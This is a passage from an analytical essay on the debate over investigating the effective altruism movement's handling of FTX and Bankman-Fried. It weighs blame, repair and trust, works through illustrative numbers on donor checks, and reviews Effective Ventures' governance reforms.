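People closer to EV raised practical objections. One told Bensinger that leaders had been short of time, lawyers had strongly advised silence, old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might demand an investigator's records. This person also thought that many leaders believed they already knew what had happened and found it rather dull. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of EV's projects, later added that the Charity Commission's inquiry was still open and that the regulator might misread a frank sentence. That was a fair reason to wait, but it no longer applied once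 the Commission published its report a month later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed that reputation had little to do with it. He thought people feared the damage from a bad inquiry so much that they would support only an excellent one, which seemed too hard for anyone to attempt. He considered this standard the main mistake. A high standard is right for an inquiry that will criticise named people, but applying it to every kind of inquiry also rules out a modest review of how warnings got lost, which could do good even if incomplete.

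### Blame, repair and trust

Much of the dispute was hard to follow because people used "investigation" to mean several different projects. The table separates some of the questions they wanted answered.

| Question | Use of the answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone outside Bankman-Fried's inner circle know of the fraud? | Blame | Documents or testimony about that person, strong enough for a grave accusation |
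| Did a particular leader hear credible reports of dishonesty and vouch for him anyway? | Blame and trust | Dated messages, accounts from both sides and the leader's reply |
| Where did the warnings stop, and why? | Repair | Confidential interviews, with no names in the result |
| Should charities check large donors more closely? | Repair | How often such donors prove fraudulent, and what checks cost and catch |
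| Should members rely on a leader's judgement of the next large donor? | Trust | The leader's own account and earlier judgements |

Trust needs its own rows because it is about the future, like repair, but concerns a particular person, like blame. A leader may have done nothing wrong and still be a poor judge of character. Another may have made a serious mistake and learned from it, like the prison nurse who retrained.

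Nate Soares gave two reasons why it is fair to ask leaders what they knew and when. If a leader's status influences how someone thinks, that person needs the answer to decide how much to keep trusting the leader. And if leaders run the informal system by which a community shares warnings, the community needs the answer to decide how to fix or replace that system. Neither reason assumes that the leader did wrong. Soares also published what he had known about Bankman-Fried, whose company Alameda had started out in the offices below those of Soares's institute.

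One reported incident is relevant to all three purposes. According to journalists, someone told a private chat group of the movement's leaders in July 2022 that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried. Someone repairing the system may only need to know that the message arrived and that nobody had the job of following it up. A member deciding whom to trust also needs to know who read it and what they did. Someone blaming a reader would also need evidence of how credible the message looked at the time and what the reader could reasonably have done about it.

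Two commenters under Kagan's post disagreed over a similar case. One thought it would show bad leadership if someone had argued that Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but was worth backing for the money. The other replied that everyone has some chance of being dishonest, and that a leader who dropped people over a tiny chance would also show bad judgement. The first then said they meant a significant probability, so the two disagreed less than it seemed. An investigator would have to establish what the leader had heard before either commenter could apply their view.

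The evidence a member needs before withdrawing trust from a leader depends on how they withdraw it. Suspicion is enough reason to stop relying on the leader's recommendations, because this does the leader little harm and the member can easily start again. A mistaken campaign to remove the leader from every board does much more damage, so it needs evidence closer to what blame requires.

Members also had to decide how much a leader's silence should raise their suspicion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that while lawyers were telling everyone to say nothing, 95 per cent of leaders with something to hide stayed silent, and so did 90 per cent of the others. Silence should then raise a 10 per cent suspicion only to 10.5 per cent. If those figures fall to 80 and 40 per cent once the legal danger has passed, continued silence should raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 18 per cent. Silence in 2022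 therefore meant very little, but it could reasonably worry people more later on. An 18 per cent suspicion would justify asking the leader again, though it would be far too low to justify blame.

### Does a repair need a case history?

The most useful exchange under Kagan's post was between Habryka and a commenter who saw little point in an inquiry. The commenter argued that rumours are a poor defence against fraud, since nobody would feel safe with a bank whose main protection was that its executives might hear gossip about a thief. Even if a rumour could have exposed FTX, it would be unwise to rely on one next time, so how well rumours worked in this case hardly matters. The commenter preferred to go straight to fixes. For example, companies whose founders planned to give away their profits could adopt parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened company accounting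 after the Enron fraud.

Habryka replied that this was why he wanted an investigation. He thought that leaders still relied mainly on rumours because they believed rumours worked well enough. A case study of how rumours had failed would motivate people to find an alternative and help them design it, since most people who cared about the problem didn't know what had and hadn't worked. He did not insist that the investigation come first, and said he would be about equally pleased to see someone build a better system for sharing warnings.

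The commenter has the better argument about financial checks. Suppose checking one very large donor costs $60,000 (K), a fraudulent donor would cost a charity $10 million (L) in repayments, legal fees and lost support, and the check would catch one fraud in five (e = 0.2). The check is then worth making if the chance that such a donor is a fraud is above K/(eL), or 3 per cent. An account of who ignored which rumour in 2018 would barely change that figure.

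But the answer depends heavily on how often the check would catch fraud. If it caught only one fraud in fifty, the threshold would be 30 per cent. FTX is a useful test, and most of the evidence is in its accounts rather than in anyone's memory. Another commenter argued that a competent auditor would have been alarmed within days to find customers' money mixed with the company's own, and noted that FTX's audit reports for 2021 gave no opinion on its internal financial controls. A charity could ask for such an opinion before accepting a large gift.

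This also partly answers people who ask how charities could have noticed what professional investors missed. An investor who expects some companies to fail loses no more from a fraud than from any other failure, and may be in a hurry to close the deal. A charity can usually wait, and a fraud exposes it to legal claims and disgrace that an honest bankruptcy would not, so it has more reason than an investor to pay for a check aimed at fraud.

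Habryka has the better argument about how warnings are passed on. Some people who had worked with Bankman-Fried reported specific dishonesty that they had seen themselves, and one reader objected that calling this "rumour" was misleading. A reformer who does not know what happened to those reports can easily choose the wrong fix. If leaders never received them, a confidential channel might help. If leaders received them but did not believe them, a new channel would change little, and the movement might need someone independent to assess complaints about powerful donors. If leaders believed them but kept quiet because of the money, even an independent assessor would need protection from the donors' friends.

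A smaller dispute shows how a case history can test a proposed lesson. One of Robinson's lessons was that organisations in the movement undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. A commenter who had held the same opinion, and wanted EV to hire more outside experts, listed all the major problems at EV that they knew of and noted whether such experts had helped. The experts had done better than the movement's own people in some cases and worse in about as many. Another reader had tried a similar exercise and also found mixed results. This evidence is rough, and a third reader pointed out that experts who arrive after a problem has developed may do worse than those who were there from the start. It was still enough to cast doubt on a lesson that had seemed obvious.

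### What changed without a postmortem?

EV did not wait for an inquiry into the movement before changing how it worked. Before the collapse neither charity had a chief executive, and in mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had only just started. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. By October 2024, according to Robinson, EV had made these changes, among others:

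- it hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff;
- it checked the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000;
- it asked board members to declare conflicts of interest whenever they voted;
- it set rules to stop projects running out of money without warning;
- it gave staff more ways to report concerns, including anonymously.

It also decided to make each of its projects a separate organisation, which the boards expected to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and while they shared a legal structure, a lawsuit over one project's donor could entangle all the others. Kagan supported the break-up and the repayment to FTX's estate, but still thought the movement was not on track to learn the right lessons.

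EV was right to make most of these changes without an inquiry. An organisation with a combined budget of over $100 million should have a chief executive, regardless of who heard what in 2018. Robinson wrote that many of the reforms would have been wise before FTX failed, and cheaper too, because urgent legal work costs more. The boards had discussed some of them earlier but mostly had not acted.

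The donor checks are less convincing as protection against another FTX. Robinson doubted that they would have uncovered the fraud, since EV's screening service relied mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. The checks may still be useful for screening other donors. EV also began to give more weight to a donor's character, sometimes without any evidence of a crime, and kept a private list of people whose money it would refuse. A fairly low standard of evidence is reasonable for such a list, as it is for a sealed list of suspects, but it would be much too low if EV published the names.

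The complete turnover of both boards is weak evidence that EV understood its mistakes and reformed. Members left for reasons that included burnout, having to withdraw from every discussion of FTX, and a misconduct claim unrelated to the fraud. Kagan left because she disagreed with how the board and other leaders had behaved. The new members may well be better, though, and EV began to consider integrity more explicitly when choosing them.

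### Could an inquiry have worked?

Robinson gave the fullest public case against a further inquiry. He said some people wanted one to restore trust by asking who knew what and when and identifying those who had behaved badly, while others wanted to improve the movement's practices, perhaps through something like a blameless postmortem. He expected an inquiry to fail at both. People with new information had legal and personal reasons not to cooperate and would probably insist on anonymity, but anonymous, general findings would not persuade sceptics that the inquiry had been thorough. He also thought that sceptics would distrust an investigator from inside the movement, and that an outsider might not understand it well enough to convince its members.

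This argument is strong against asking one inquiry to do everything, but much weaker against a confidential review meant only to fix systems. Such a review could promise anonymity, as Danish aviation does, and readers could judge most of its recommendations on their merits without knowing who had said what. A separate investigator could put a few factual questions to the leaders members most wanted to hear from, and publish their answers. The investigator could not compel anyone to reply, but members would know who had refused.

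Some useful work did not require witnesses. Robinson found that people who wanted an inquiry often didn't know how much was already public, so he added a long list of links to his account. Somebody could have turned that material into a single chronology for a small fraction of what the Mintz investigation cost. One community member had already tried something similar in April 2024, going through events in order and asking how each might have contributed and what should change.

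Interviews would have taken more work. One commenter guessed that a full inquiry would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's time. Others suggested that, to make witnesses less afraid, organisations could promise not to sue anyone for defamation over what they said about FTX, and a donor could offer to pay witnesses' legal fees. Offering to pay the fees might cost little, because people often bring weak lawsuits in the hope that the expense will force a settlement, and they would have less reason to sue a witness whose fees were covered. The donor should not promise to pay damages as well, since that would make witnesses more attractive to sue.

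Without an official investigator, the work may fall to whoever volunteers. One commenter under Kagan's post offered to begin an inquiry, citing free time, good contacts among former insiders and no conflicts of interest. The commenter added that objections without arguments would only be a reason to work harder. Such independence is valuable for finding out how a system failed. But a volunteer has no power to protect witnesses and no duty to show people a criticism before publishing it, so a volunteer inquiry would do better to leave out individual blame.
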